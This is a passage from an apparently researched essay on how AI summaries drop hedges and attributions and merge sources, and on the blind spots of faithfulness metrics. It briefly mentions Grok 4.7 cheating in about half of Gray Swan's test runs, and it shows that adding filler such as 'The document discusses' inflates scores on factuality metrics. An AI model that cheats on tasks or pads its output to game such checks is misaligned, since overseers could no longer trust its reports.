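A text counted as generalized if its conclusions contained any of these. Switches to generics were the most common type in the older models' summaries, and new recommendations were rare, at 3 to 6 summaries in 200. The table gives the share of summaries with a broad conclusion when the prompt simply asked for a summary of the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty percent of the abstracts themselves had a broad conclusion.

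| Developer | Models from 2024 | Models from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34%, GPT-4 Turbo 50% | ChatGPT-4o 65%, ChatGPT-4.5 41% |
| Meta | LLaMA 2 51% | LLaMA 3.3 89% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 19% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40% |
| DeepSeek | not tested | DeepSeek 46% |

Subtracting the abstracts' 20% gives what the researchers call overall overgeneralization. Depending on the wording of the request, it ranged from 26% to 67% for DeepSeek, 45% to 60% for ChatGPT-4o and 56% to 73% for LLaMA 3.3. The paper's headline range of 26% to 73% comes from these three models. The Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%. Narrowing was rare. With the simple request, the 2025 models broadened 14% to 71% of the medical abstracts and narrowed 2% to 5%.

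The researchers also compared summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper calls this "nearly five times more likely", but odds ratios exaggerate differences in frequency when the outcome is common. If half of the expert summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 83%. The 4.85 is also an average over models that differed widely. Converting the paper's regression estimates gives odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The experts' summaries did not differ detectably from the articles, though Peters and Chin-Yee note that press officers, who have more reason to hype a result, might have done worse.

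These numbers count a type of wording, so they are not rates of false statements. Many of the broadened claims kept a "may" or a "suggests", and the researchers did not judge whether the evidence would have supported the wider claim. Some changes are slight, as with the Mediterranean diet, while calling dulaglutide "safe" goes well beyond the original conclusion. The counts also depend on how narrow the source's conclusion was. Of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts, 88 already had a broad conclusion, which left little for a summary to broaden.

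### Whether newer models still do worse

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to overgeneralize more, except for ChatGPT-4.5, and that Claude stayed close to the original texts throughout. The table mostly supports this. The average is 38.5% for the four older models and 52% for the six newer ones, and the rise from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3 is very large. Claude looks less exceptional, since its share rose from 19% to 40%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's difference from the abstracts narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064), but that is only weak evidence that there was no difference.

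All ten models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models. The nearest evidence is from Liao and colleagues, who asked models to revise a paragraph so that it would hold up under peer review. The share of claims that OpenAI's models weakened or narrowed rose from 15% for GPT-4o to 28% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for GPT-6 Astra. But the share was only 3% to 11% when models were asked only to polish the paragraph, and revising a paragraph is a different job from summarizing a paper. It is still unknown whether current models overgeneralize more or less in ordinary summaries than the 2025 models did.

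Some limits models add are of little use. Liao and colleagues count phrases such as "the evaluated settings" as unsupported qualifications when the text never names the settings. From a phrase like that in a summary of Gray Swan's results, readers would learn that the finding has limits, but not that it comes from 25 scenarios.

### How people and models read general statements

A missing condition matters more the more widely readers apply the general statement that replaces it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 18 findings from psychology and medicine as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge. They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate how widely each finding applied, how credible it was and how likely they were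 to follow it up. They put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 separate chats each.

Laypeople rated the generics as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, as the researchers had predicted. The models' ratings were higher still, although the researchers had expected them to be lower than laypeople's. A scientist who writes "agents cheat on ordinary tasks" for colleagues may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands.

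The researchers think the models' ratings help explain why model summaries so often contain generics, because the models associate that wording with wider scope and stronger evidence. This link is a conjecture, since the study did not ask the models to summarize anything. The 50 chats with one model are also repeated samples from a single system, so they vary less than answers from 50 people would.

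### Conditions that the abstract has already lost

A summarizer can also repeat a claim that was already too broad in its source. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and that this is becoming more common. In their invented example, researchers test GPT-4o mini with its reasoning mode off and without tools or web search, the abstract reports that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis", and a news headline changes "language models" to "AI". Checking the full paper does not always help, since only 18.4% of the full texts give the evaluation date.

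Abstracts can also state results more firmly than the rest of the paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, by Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield, covers articles from eight journals of one publisher. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored from 1 to 10 how strongly each article claimed its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. Between 193 and 2,955 articles per journal had all three sections. In six journals the discussion had the lowest average score, while the humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

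Thelwall is concerned that paywalls often leave a model with only the abstract. However, GPT-OSS read the whole article before scoring the three sections in one answer, so the experiment did not show what a model concludes from an abstract alone. A direct test would compare summaries by models given only the abstract with summaries by models given the full text.

### Which conditions can go

A summary has to leave out most conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor compare the systems a paper tested with the systems a reasonable reader would take it to be about, and their comparison suggests a way to choose which conditions to keep. If removing a condition would lead an ordinary reader to apply the claim to a case where the source does not support it, such as another model, a later date or a future in which an assumption fails, the condition has to stay. A shorter phrase may be enough to exclude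 that case.

A summary of the Grok 4.7 result can leave out the number of scenarios, because a reader who doesn't know it will not draw a wrong conclusion about the model. It must mention that the figure comes from a test, since "cheats half the time" would include everyday use. "Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's test runs" is short enough for a headline. A summary of the timeline forecast must keep "if it comes this century" because of the 20% chance that it does not. It must also keep the cost limit, since most readers would count a system that matched professionals at ten times their price as AGI, but the panel's dates do not apply to such a system. The word "affordable" would be enough. By the same test, a summary of METR's October review must keep limited capabilities as the main reason for the low risk.

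A vague caveat often doesn't tell readers how a result is limited. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute summarized another survey in a blog post, reporting that superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected AI to beat their benchmark score by 2028. The post added that "the significance of that achievement is debated". Good Judgment, which has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report had explained why. The human score dates from 2024, and many of the questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and sports, where AI has an advantage. The post mentioned the dispute, but a reader could easily assume that the forecast covered geopolitics, where the report's respondents thought AI still struggled.

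The test depends on guessing what readers will assume, and the survey of laypeople and scientists suggests that a sentence safe for specialists may mislead other readers. Peters and Chin-Yee avoid this guesswork with a stricter rule, which counts any conclusion broader than the source's as an error when someone asks only for a summary. The rule rejects some harmless changes of tense, but that is less of a drawback for AI test results, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and a present-tense claim about "Claude" or "Gemini" may soon refer to a model that nobody tested.

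## How claims lose their speaker or are merged with others

A lawsuit can make many claims about harm from AI with hardly any hedging. The complaint, which opens the case, usually states bluntly what the plaintiff says happened and will have to prove. News reports rely on "allege" or a similar word to show that the claims come from one side and that no court has yet agreed with them. A summarizer that drops that word may change the meaning more than one that drops a hedge such as "might".

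### What "allege" carries

On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, each in its own courts. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, put Iowa's main accusations into one sentence for the Associated Press: the chatbot is giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt others or kill themselves. The attribution, "Iowa's lawsuit said", comes only at the very end, and without it the sentence reads as an established fact about ChatGPT.

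Something similar has already happened without a language model. The Singapore news site AsiaOne ran what appears to be the same wire story under the title *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The page's short description, the kind that search engines and social networks show as a preview, cuts off partway through the accusations, before the words "Iowa's lawsuit said". Its opening sentence mentions that states are suing, so a careful reader can work out who is making the accusations, but a summarizer given only the preview would have no explicit attribution to keep.

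*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from the newsletter Platformer, names the speaker before each claim. The attorneys general sued, "alleging that" ChatGPT coaches users to harm themselves and others, and "the states argue" introduces a longer list of accusations. A summarizer could cut the end of either sentence and keep the attribution. It can still lose the speaker if it breaks the list into bullet points, because one "argue" covers every item and would have to be repeated in each bullet.

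"Allege" also marks a claim as unproven, and a summary can lose that meaning even when it names the right speaker. For example, "Iowa found that ChatGPT encourages paranoia" inflates certainty by presenting an accusation as the result of an inquiry. "Claims", by contrast, suggests doubt. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, used it against the company in "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe".

Dropping an attribution can also favour the defendant. OpenAI told the Associated Press that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. The company offered its own figures in its defence, and a summary that omits "OpenAI said" presents them as established fact, though nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

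A summary of the same story could easily misattribute a statistic. The story also reports that ChatGPT has nearly half the American market, a figure from the lawsuits. If a summarizer credited both figures to the lawsuits, the numbers would be correct, but the states would seem to concede part of the defence, that teenagers mostly use ChatGPT for worthwhile things. A smaller error would be to write that eight states accuse ChatGPT of sometimes discouraging teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. Levy credits that allegation to Arizona, and the other seven states filed separate complaints.

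### Opinions that become statements

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, looked for errors in tasks a reporter might give a language model. They collected 300 documents about the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They asked five questions of ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites passages. The questions ranged from the dominant arguments for a ban to the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with page numbers. Each tool answered every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one statement that the documents didn't support.

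The tools seldom invented facts, but they added remarks about a document's purpose or audience that had no basis in the text. They also turned attributed opinions into plain statements, which the researchers call attribution drift. A senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, and concerns that a news article had quoted from a source appeared as the tool's own. Some answers kept a hedge, such as "is seen as", but omitted who held the view.

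The study shows that attribution drift happens, but not how often. One researcher annotated all the answers, so we don't know whether a second reader would have marked the same sentences. The study put nearly all the errors in a "miscellaneous" category and did not count lost speakers separately. If the 40 answers were independent, the 30% error rate would have a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. Hagar and colleagues recommend choosing tools like NotebookLM, which made errors in 2 of 15 answers (13%), compared with 40% for the other two tools. But a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in seven if all the tools were equally reliable.

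The paper's counts for ChatGPT and Gemini also look swapped. It reports errors in 4 of 10 answers for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT is the tool that skipped the 300-document round and so should have the 10 answers. The number of errors points the same way. The average faulty answer had 4 errors for Gemini, 1.5 for ChatGPT and 3 for NotebookLM, and the paper puts the 5 most serious errors at 14% of the total. As printed, the counts give 31 errors, of which 5 would be 16%. Swapped, they give

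(6 × 4) + (4 × 1.5) + (2 × 3) = 36 errors,

and 5 of 36 is 14%. Both tools have a 40% rate either way, but after the correction Gemini accounts for two thirds of all the errors.

These versions date from the summer of 2025. Some later models rarely drop a name they are given, at least for single quotations. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a quotation and asked them to summarize, in one sentence at most, the context in which someone wrote it. The prompt didn't ask for the author. In one version, the researchers supplied five quotations with their authors' names, and the quotation to be summarized was one of the five. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to give the right author less than 3% of the time. GPT-5.1 failed 4% to 12% of the time, depending on the race and gender of the authors, while GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1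 and Llama 4 Maverick failed 15% to 32% of the time. Models omitted the names of white authors less often than those of Latino and Asian authors, by about six percentage points on average.

Berman and colleagues do not treat every omitted name as a mistake, since the user never asked for one. Someone who pastes in a quotation may already know who wrote it. Readers of a summarized risk report usually don't know who made a claim, so leaving out the name would do more harm in a summary.

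### Scoring each speaker separately

Automatic measures tend to miss misattribution because every word of a summary can be right except the names. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, demonstrate this with three speakers discussing office spending. John strongly supports a proposal to spend more on doughnuts, Paul believes it is a waste of money, and Ringo thinks the money should go on pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of this exchange, both as a whole and speaker by speaker, using BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning.

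| Summary | Scored as a whole | Scored speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

When each summary is scored as a whole, the one that has John opposing the doughnuts and Paul supporting them scores 0.72, and the fair paraphrase scores 0.62. The first reuses the speakers' own words but attributes them to the wrong people, while the paraphrase attributes each view correctly but in different words. An AI example would be a summary of METR's October review that matches nearly every word of the source but swaps the two organizations' views, saying that Anthropic attributes the low risk mainly to limited capabilities and METR relies more on safeguards.

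To score speaker by speaker, Cunningham and colleagues have another model read only the summary and write down what it attributes to John. They compare this reconstruction with what John actually said, repeat the process for everyone else, and take the average:

score = (1/n) × Σ BERTScore(iₖ, ŝₖ)

Here n is the number of speeches, iₖ is the k-th speech and ŝₖ is its reconstruction from the summary. When the summary omits Ringo, his reconstruction is empty and scores 0. If John and Paul each score 0.77, as in the faithful summary, the average is (0.77 + 0.77 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.51, which matches the table. When the summary swaps John's and Paul's opinions, each reconstruction contradicts the original speech but still concerns doughnuts and money. If Ringo still scores 0.77, the other two must average about 0.37, so a reversed opinion scores nearly half as much as a correct one.

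The new method scores the fair paraphrase only 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the two faulty summaries, and the paraphrase's score is still much closer to theirs than to the faithful summary's. No cut-off score would reliably separate a good summary from one that swaps two speakers. The method works better for comparing how groups of speakers are treated across many summaries.

### Who disappears from a debate

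Cunningham and colleagues applied it to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, summarized every debate in English, once from the official English translation and once from the multilingual original. Each summary was produced in four ways, for a total of 2,000 summaries. A sixth model, Qwen3, did the reconstructions. Three experts checked the reconstructions for a sample of 30 speakers, and 96% of their judgements were favourable.

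An average debate had about 25 speeches, so a short summary could not do justice to all of them. The researchers wanted to know whether the losses fell evenly. They fitted a curve for each model that predicts a speaker's score from x, the speaker's place in the debate, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311, so a speaker halfway through the debate has a predicted score of about 0.17. The scores below come from the same calculation for all five models, each of which summarized the whole debate in one step.

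| Model | First speaker | Halfway | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The Claude models represented the opening speakers far better than all other speakers. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the closing speakers and ignored many in the middle. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5 has an order bias. One passage describes it as the only model without one, another describes all the models as having one, and the coefficients show a modest but statistically significant decline from early speakers to late ones. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias, but summarizing in stages reduced it.

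Language mattered less than speaking order. Speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles, which the researchers used as a rough guide to how much training text exists, fared worse in the summaries, even when the models worked from the official English translations. The researchers suspect that the Parliament's translations had already lost information, since translators often worked through a third language. The measure may also explain part of the gap, because it compares each reconstruction with the original speech using software that is weaker in less common languages. There were also few speeches in those languages.

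Left-of-centre parties were represented better in the Claude summaries, and in Phi-4's once the researchers had reduced its order bias, mainly because the summaries included more of what their members said. The evidence on misrepresentation is harder to interpret because a speaker whom the summary leaves out gets a perfect accuracy score, since the summary attributes nothing false to them. A party whose members are often left out can therefore score well on accuracy.

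Few AI risk reports have 25 speakers, but a legislative hearing on AI might, and so might a bundle of articles about one incident that an assistant reads before answering. If models treat such a bundle as they treat a debate, the order of the documents could determine whose account a reader sees. A company's reply to an accusation would be at risk of being left out whenever it came in the middle.

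### One dispute, several wrong sentences

Source merging is hardest to notice when the speakers are talking about the same thing. A good example is the argument in November 2026 over whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on a view that she described as common inside Anthropic. Her article drew on several speakers:

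- People familiar with internal discussions, whom she did not name, told her that some employees agree humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in a February interview that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI. He had also said that there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge, even if they decide worse.
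- An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.
- Critics called the handover a slippery slope to forfeiting free will.
- Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had publicly defended human control without naming Anthropic.

The article's text keeps these speakers apart, but the phrase "Anthropic vision" in its title turns a view that the sources credited to some employees into a company position. A summarizer could go further and write, "Anthropic and its chief executive want humans to surrender their free will to AI."

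None of the speakers said that. The employees' view concerned authority over decisions, and "free will" was the critics' description of where it might lead. Amodei spoke of particular kinds of decision and named an exception. The sentence also attributes the claim to the company, whose only statement in the article points the other way. A reader who checked the sentence word by word could still find nearly all of it in the article.

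Amodei replied the same day, writing that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI systems and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do" (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said the reporting had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills 2026) makes the same distinction, reporting that Amodei opposes handing over governance but has more mixed views on automating specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its reporting, which had covered Anthropic's response at length.

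Summaries can also misreport Amodei's reply. "Amodei denied that Anthropic employees favour handing authority to AI" overstates his denial, which was about his own beliefs. Neither Castro nor Mills quotes him disputing what his staff think. "Axios's report was false, according to Anthropic" turns a complaint about framing into a rejection of the whole story, and a summary that stops at the denial leaves out that Axios stood by its work. Even "AI leaders agree that humans should stay in control" would mislead. Castro points out that Altman's comments resemble Amodei's stated position, but Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about control without doing anything different in their products.

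Two accurate reports can also seem to contradict each other. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) says that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic. According to Castro, Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight. Both can be right if he cited those essays and interviews but did not address the remarks Axios had quoted. A summarizer given both articles might pick one version, or report a disagreement between journalists that doesn't exist.

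### Whether summaries keep a disagreement

*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) tests how a language model summarizes conflicting accounts of a night attack on the Ottoman army in 1462, which the Romanian Wikipedia treats as more heroic than the Turkish one does. The researchers extracted conflicting claims from the two articles, gave them to the model with four different instructions, and had an LLM judge score the results from 0 to 1. With a plain request to summarize the sources, the summary scored 0.60 for preserving the conflict and 0.47 for neutrality, often because the model chose one side's version. An instruction to preserve the conflict and state who says what scored 1.00 on both. An instruction to write as a peer-reviewed historian scored 1.00 and 0.97, although it didn't mention disagreement.

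That test covered one battle and used one judge, and the researchers had already picked out the conflicting claims, so the model didn't have to find them. A larger test suggests that some models find and keep disagreements better than others. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where critics openly contradict one another on at least one aspect of about 40% of films. Five models each combined every film's reviews into one summary, and an LLM judge scored from 1 to 10 how well the summary kept the contrast.

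GPT-5 scored 6.66 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.18, though their BERTScores were almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.83. Model size did not fully explain the gap, because Qwen3 4B scored 6.68, about the same as GPT-5. When Qwen3 4B answered a series of questions about the reviews and wrote its summary from the answers, its score fell to 2.78. An intermediate step can therefore remove a disagreement that the same model would have kept if it had summarized the reviews directly.

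Less encouraging figures come from Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*. (This is a different Liu from the one whose study compared human and model summaries.) They took 100 contentious questions with web passages that disagreed about the answer, and had GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3 32B write a three-paragraph report on each subject. Another model split the reports into single claims and checked every claim against every passage. Their main measure is

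CS-C = (claims that at least one passage supports and at least one contradicts) ÷ (all claims)

With a basic prompt, the result was 51% to 54%. Asking the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered it by one or two points. A detailed set of rules, which included attributing information to its source, did no better for the GPT models and raised Qwen3's result to 56%.

The measure cannot show that half of what these models write ignores contrary evidence. Suppose a report on the Axios dispute contains the sentence "Mills reported that some employees favour a handover, while Amodei rejects the idea". The checking model may split this into two claims and mark each as contested because some article contradicts it, so the report gets a worse score for presenting both sides. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suspect that this is why the detailed rules failed to help. The measure does better with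 a single qualified sentence, such as one recommending vaccination for most people except those with certain allergies, because a passage counts as support if it backs any part of the claim.

This probably explains much of the gap between the two studies on prompting. An instruction to name each side earned full marks in the Wikipedia test, where the judge looked for named sides, but almost nothing in the ConflictScore test, which can penalize naming them. The Wikipedia test's standard is more useful for a risk report because readers need to know which side said what.

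*AutoJourn* (2026), which presents a system that summarizes the views of a position's supporters and opponents, notes that no established benchmark exists for summarizing several perspectives while preserving each side's stance. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023) had earlier introduced a benchmark for summarizing diverse and conflicting news coverage. Its prompts tell the model to explain the differences between sources, not just mention the topics on which they differ. By that standard, "Axios and Amodei disagree about AI and control" preserves very little, because it omits that the dispute is partly about whether running a country and driving a car are the same kind of decision.

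Naming both sides can also make them seem more equally credible than they are. Creanga and colleagues distinguish disputes over interpretation from factual contradictions. If one source reports 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, a summary should report the discrepancy, but that doesn't make the two figures equally credible. The Axios dispute contains both kinds of disagreement. Anyone can look up Amodei's past remarks and judge whether Mills described them fairly. But her account of what some employees think rests on people she did not name, so readers cannot check it. A summary that reads "Axios says one thing and Amodei another" hides this difference.

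## What standard faithfulness metrics detect and miss

Most tests described so far each look for one kind of loss, such as a firmer verb or a missing speaker. People who compare summarizers more often use general-purpose faithfulness metrics, which compare a summary with its source and return a single score. These metrics work in very different ways, so a summary that drops a hedge or a speaker can score well on one and badly on another.

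If a report says, "Lee thinks the risk is probably low", the attribution is "Lee thinks" and the hedge is "probably".

### Shared words and similar meanings

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, counts the words or short word sequences that two texts have in common. Researchers usually compare a summary with one that a person has written, but they can also compare it with the source. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and its F1 score is

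2 × (shared words) ÷ (words in the source + words in the summary)

If the source is "Lee thinks the risk is probably low", the summary "Lee thinks the risk is low" drops the hedge. All six of its words appear in the source, so its word-overlap F1 score is still 2 × 6 ÷ (7 + 6) ≈ 0.92 out of 1. "Lee believes the danger is likely small" is a faithful paraphrase, but it shares only "Lee", "the" and "is" with the source, so it scores 2 × 3 ÷ (7 + 7) ≈ 0.43.

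The table adds three more faulty summaries and a second version of the metric, ROUGE-2 precision, which is the share of the summary's two-word sequences that also occur in the source.

| Summary | Change | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee thinks the risk is low | hedge dropped | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Kim thinks the risk is probably low | wrong speaker | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| The risk is probably low | speaker dropped | 0.83 | 1.00 |
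| The risk is low | hedge and speaker dropped | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Lee believes the danger is likely small | faithful paraphrase | 0.43 | 0.00 |

Every faulty summary outscores the faithful one on both versions. The summary that leaves out Lee gets a perfect ROUGE-2 precision score because cutting words from the start of a sentence creates no new word pairs. Cutting words from the end doesn't either, so the Associated Press's sentence about ChatGPT would keep a perfect score without "Iowa's lawsuit said".

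BERTScore matches words by meaning instead of requiring identical words. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. For every word in the summary, the metric finds the source word with the most similar numbers, and the average similarity is the precision. Matching from source to summary gives the recall, and F1 combines the two. "Danger" can match "risk", which raises the paraphrase's score. But each word in "Lee thinks the risk is low" also has a close match in the source, and the missing "probably" lowers only the recall, where it is one word in seven. In a report of several thousand words, the omission would barely change the score. Reversed opinions can also score well, which is why Cunningham and colleagues scored each speaker separately.

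Du and colleagues computed BERTScore for language models' rewrites of hospital documents. Without special prompting, the rewrites scored 82.0% to 84.7%, but fewer than half of the diagnoses that remained in them kept their original level of certainty. The researchers' count may overstate that loss of certainty.

BERTScore was higher for better rewrites. When the prompt told the models to keep hedged statements hedged, the share of diagnoses at the right level rose by 7 to 19 percentage points and BERTScore rose by about 2. Across the 12 combinations of model, task and prompt, BERTScore gives nearly the same ranking as the share of diagnoses at the right level (a rank correlation of about 0.94). One possible reason is that the prompt also told the models to stay close to the source's meaning and detail, which would raise any measure of similarity. A single BERTScore is hard to interpret, though,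 because even the worst combination's score looks respectable. That combination kept 34% of the levels and scored 82.0%, while the best kept 63% and scored 86.5%.

### Entailment and questions

Entailment models come closer to answering a reader's question of whether the source supports the summary. As *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) explains, these methods treat the source as a premise and the summary as a hypothesis, then estimate how likely the premise is to guarantee the hypothesis.

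An ideal entailment model would detect that a summary has dropped the speaker, even if the summary keeps the hedge. "Lee thinks the risk is probably low" does not entail "the risk is low", because Lee could think so when the risk is high. It also does not entail "the risk is probably low", because Lee may have misjudged the evidence.

An entailment-based metric would not catch certainty deflation, where a summary states a claim with less certainty than its source does. If Lee thinks the risk is probably low, then Lee also thinks it may be low, so the weaker statement passes. A summary that reduced METR's best guess that the risk was low to "METR could not exclude that the risk was low" would also pass.

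The summary "Lee thinks the risk is low" is harder to judge if Lee said only that the risk is probably low. Strictly, it drops a hedge, but many readers would accept it because "thinks" already signals some doubt, and a model trained on those readers' labels will probably accept it too. Training data has long been a weak point. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* cites a 2019 study which found that models trained on standard entailment data transferred poorly to summaries. Some metrics, including the widely used SummaC, also compare only one pair of sentences at a time. If a report sets out a company's position in plain sentences under the heading "Anthropic's view", such a metric may match an unattributed summary to one of those sentences and miss the lost attribution.

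Question-answering metrics use one model to write questions based on the summary and another to answer them from both the summary and the source. The score reflects how often the answers agree. For example, the source might read "Lee thinks the risk is probably low". If the summary reads "Kim thinks the risk is probably low", the first model might write the question "Who thinks the risk is probably low?" The summary gives Kim and the source gives Lee, so the metric catches the misattribution. If the summary instead reads "Lee thinks the risk is low", the question might be "Who thinks the risk is low?" Both texts give Lee, so the metric misses the lost hedge. Catching it would take a question such as "How sure is Lee?", but these systems usually generate questions about names and things.

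If the summary never mentions Lee, a metric that writes questions from the summary won't produce one about the speaker. Some metrics also write questions from the source and check whether the summary can answer them. That would expose the missing name, but it would also lower the summary's score for any detail reasonably left out.

### How well the older metrics work

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tests metrics on known errors. The researchers paid people to make small changes to summaries of news articles that each added one error. This produced 889 pairs of original and edited summaries, and for 693 of them the researchers told the editor which type of error to introduce. They measured each metric's consistency, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the edited version lower, and its ROC AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than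 a randomly chosen faulty one. An ROC AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The table shows 5 of the 12 metrics on the 693 pairs.

| Metric | Method | Consistency | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | shared word pairs | 67.2% | 53.2% |
| BERTScore | similar meanings | 81.4% | 55.0% |
| SummaC | entailment | 68.4% | 55.9% |
| QuestEval | questions | 78.6% | 62.0% |
| QAFactEval | questions | 84.0% | 71.5% |

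BERTScore usually gave a summary a lower score after an edit had made it worse, but its ability to separate good summaries from bad ones was close to chance. The sentence about Lee shows how this can happen. An exact copy of the source scores 1.00 on ROUGE-1 and the version without "probably" scores 0.92, so ROUGE-1 ranks that pair correctly. But the faithful paraphrase scores 0.43, so no cut-off can accept it and reject the version without the hedge. Someone checking a new summary has no corrected version to compare it with, so ROC AUC is the more relevant figure.

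BUMP's error types cover wrong actions, wrong people or things, wrong circumstances and unclear references, but not hedges or attribution. One pair does involve certainty. In the original summary, the footballer Jordan Henderson signs a new contract, and in the edited version he is "considering signing" it. Eight of the 12 metrics scored the edited version lower. All 12 gave a lower score when another editor changed the same summary to say that Henderson had "discouraged" a teammate instead of urging him. This is a single example, and the edit weakens a claim instead of strengthening it, but the change is similar in size to many in risk reports.

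Later metrics use models trained specifically to check summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested three of these alongside SummaC, QuestEval and an LLM judge. They trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone, then used it to sort the summaries into easy, medium and hard cases. All six metrics did worse on the hard cases.

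The researchers also found that adding filler, either "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document, raised the scores of SummaC and the three trained metrics by 0.1 to 0.15 on average. For most of these metrics, correcting a real error brought a similar gain. In one hand-picked example, a false statement about water went from 0.005 to 0.49 on a metric called MiniCheck when they added "The document discusses". The phrase looks like an attribution but names nobody, so a summarizer that opened every summary with it could score higher on these metrics without telling readers who made any of the claims.

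### Splitting a summary into claims

Another family of metrics breaks a summary into short claims, checks each one and reports

(supported claims) ÷ (all claims)

A splitter is usually meant to produce claims that each state one fact and make sense alone. Depending on its instructions, it might keep "Lee thinks the risk is probably low" whole, or it might split it into "Lee has assessed the risk" and "The risk is probably low", which removes "Lee thinks" from the claim about risk. A strict checker will then reject the second claim because the source doesn't guarantee it, so a word-for-word copy of the source will score only 0.5. A lenient checker will accept the claim, but it will also accept it from a summary that never mentioned Lee. Even an excellent checker can't treat the claim differently in the attributed and unattributed summaries, because after the split it is the same in both.

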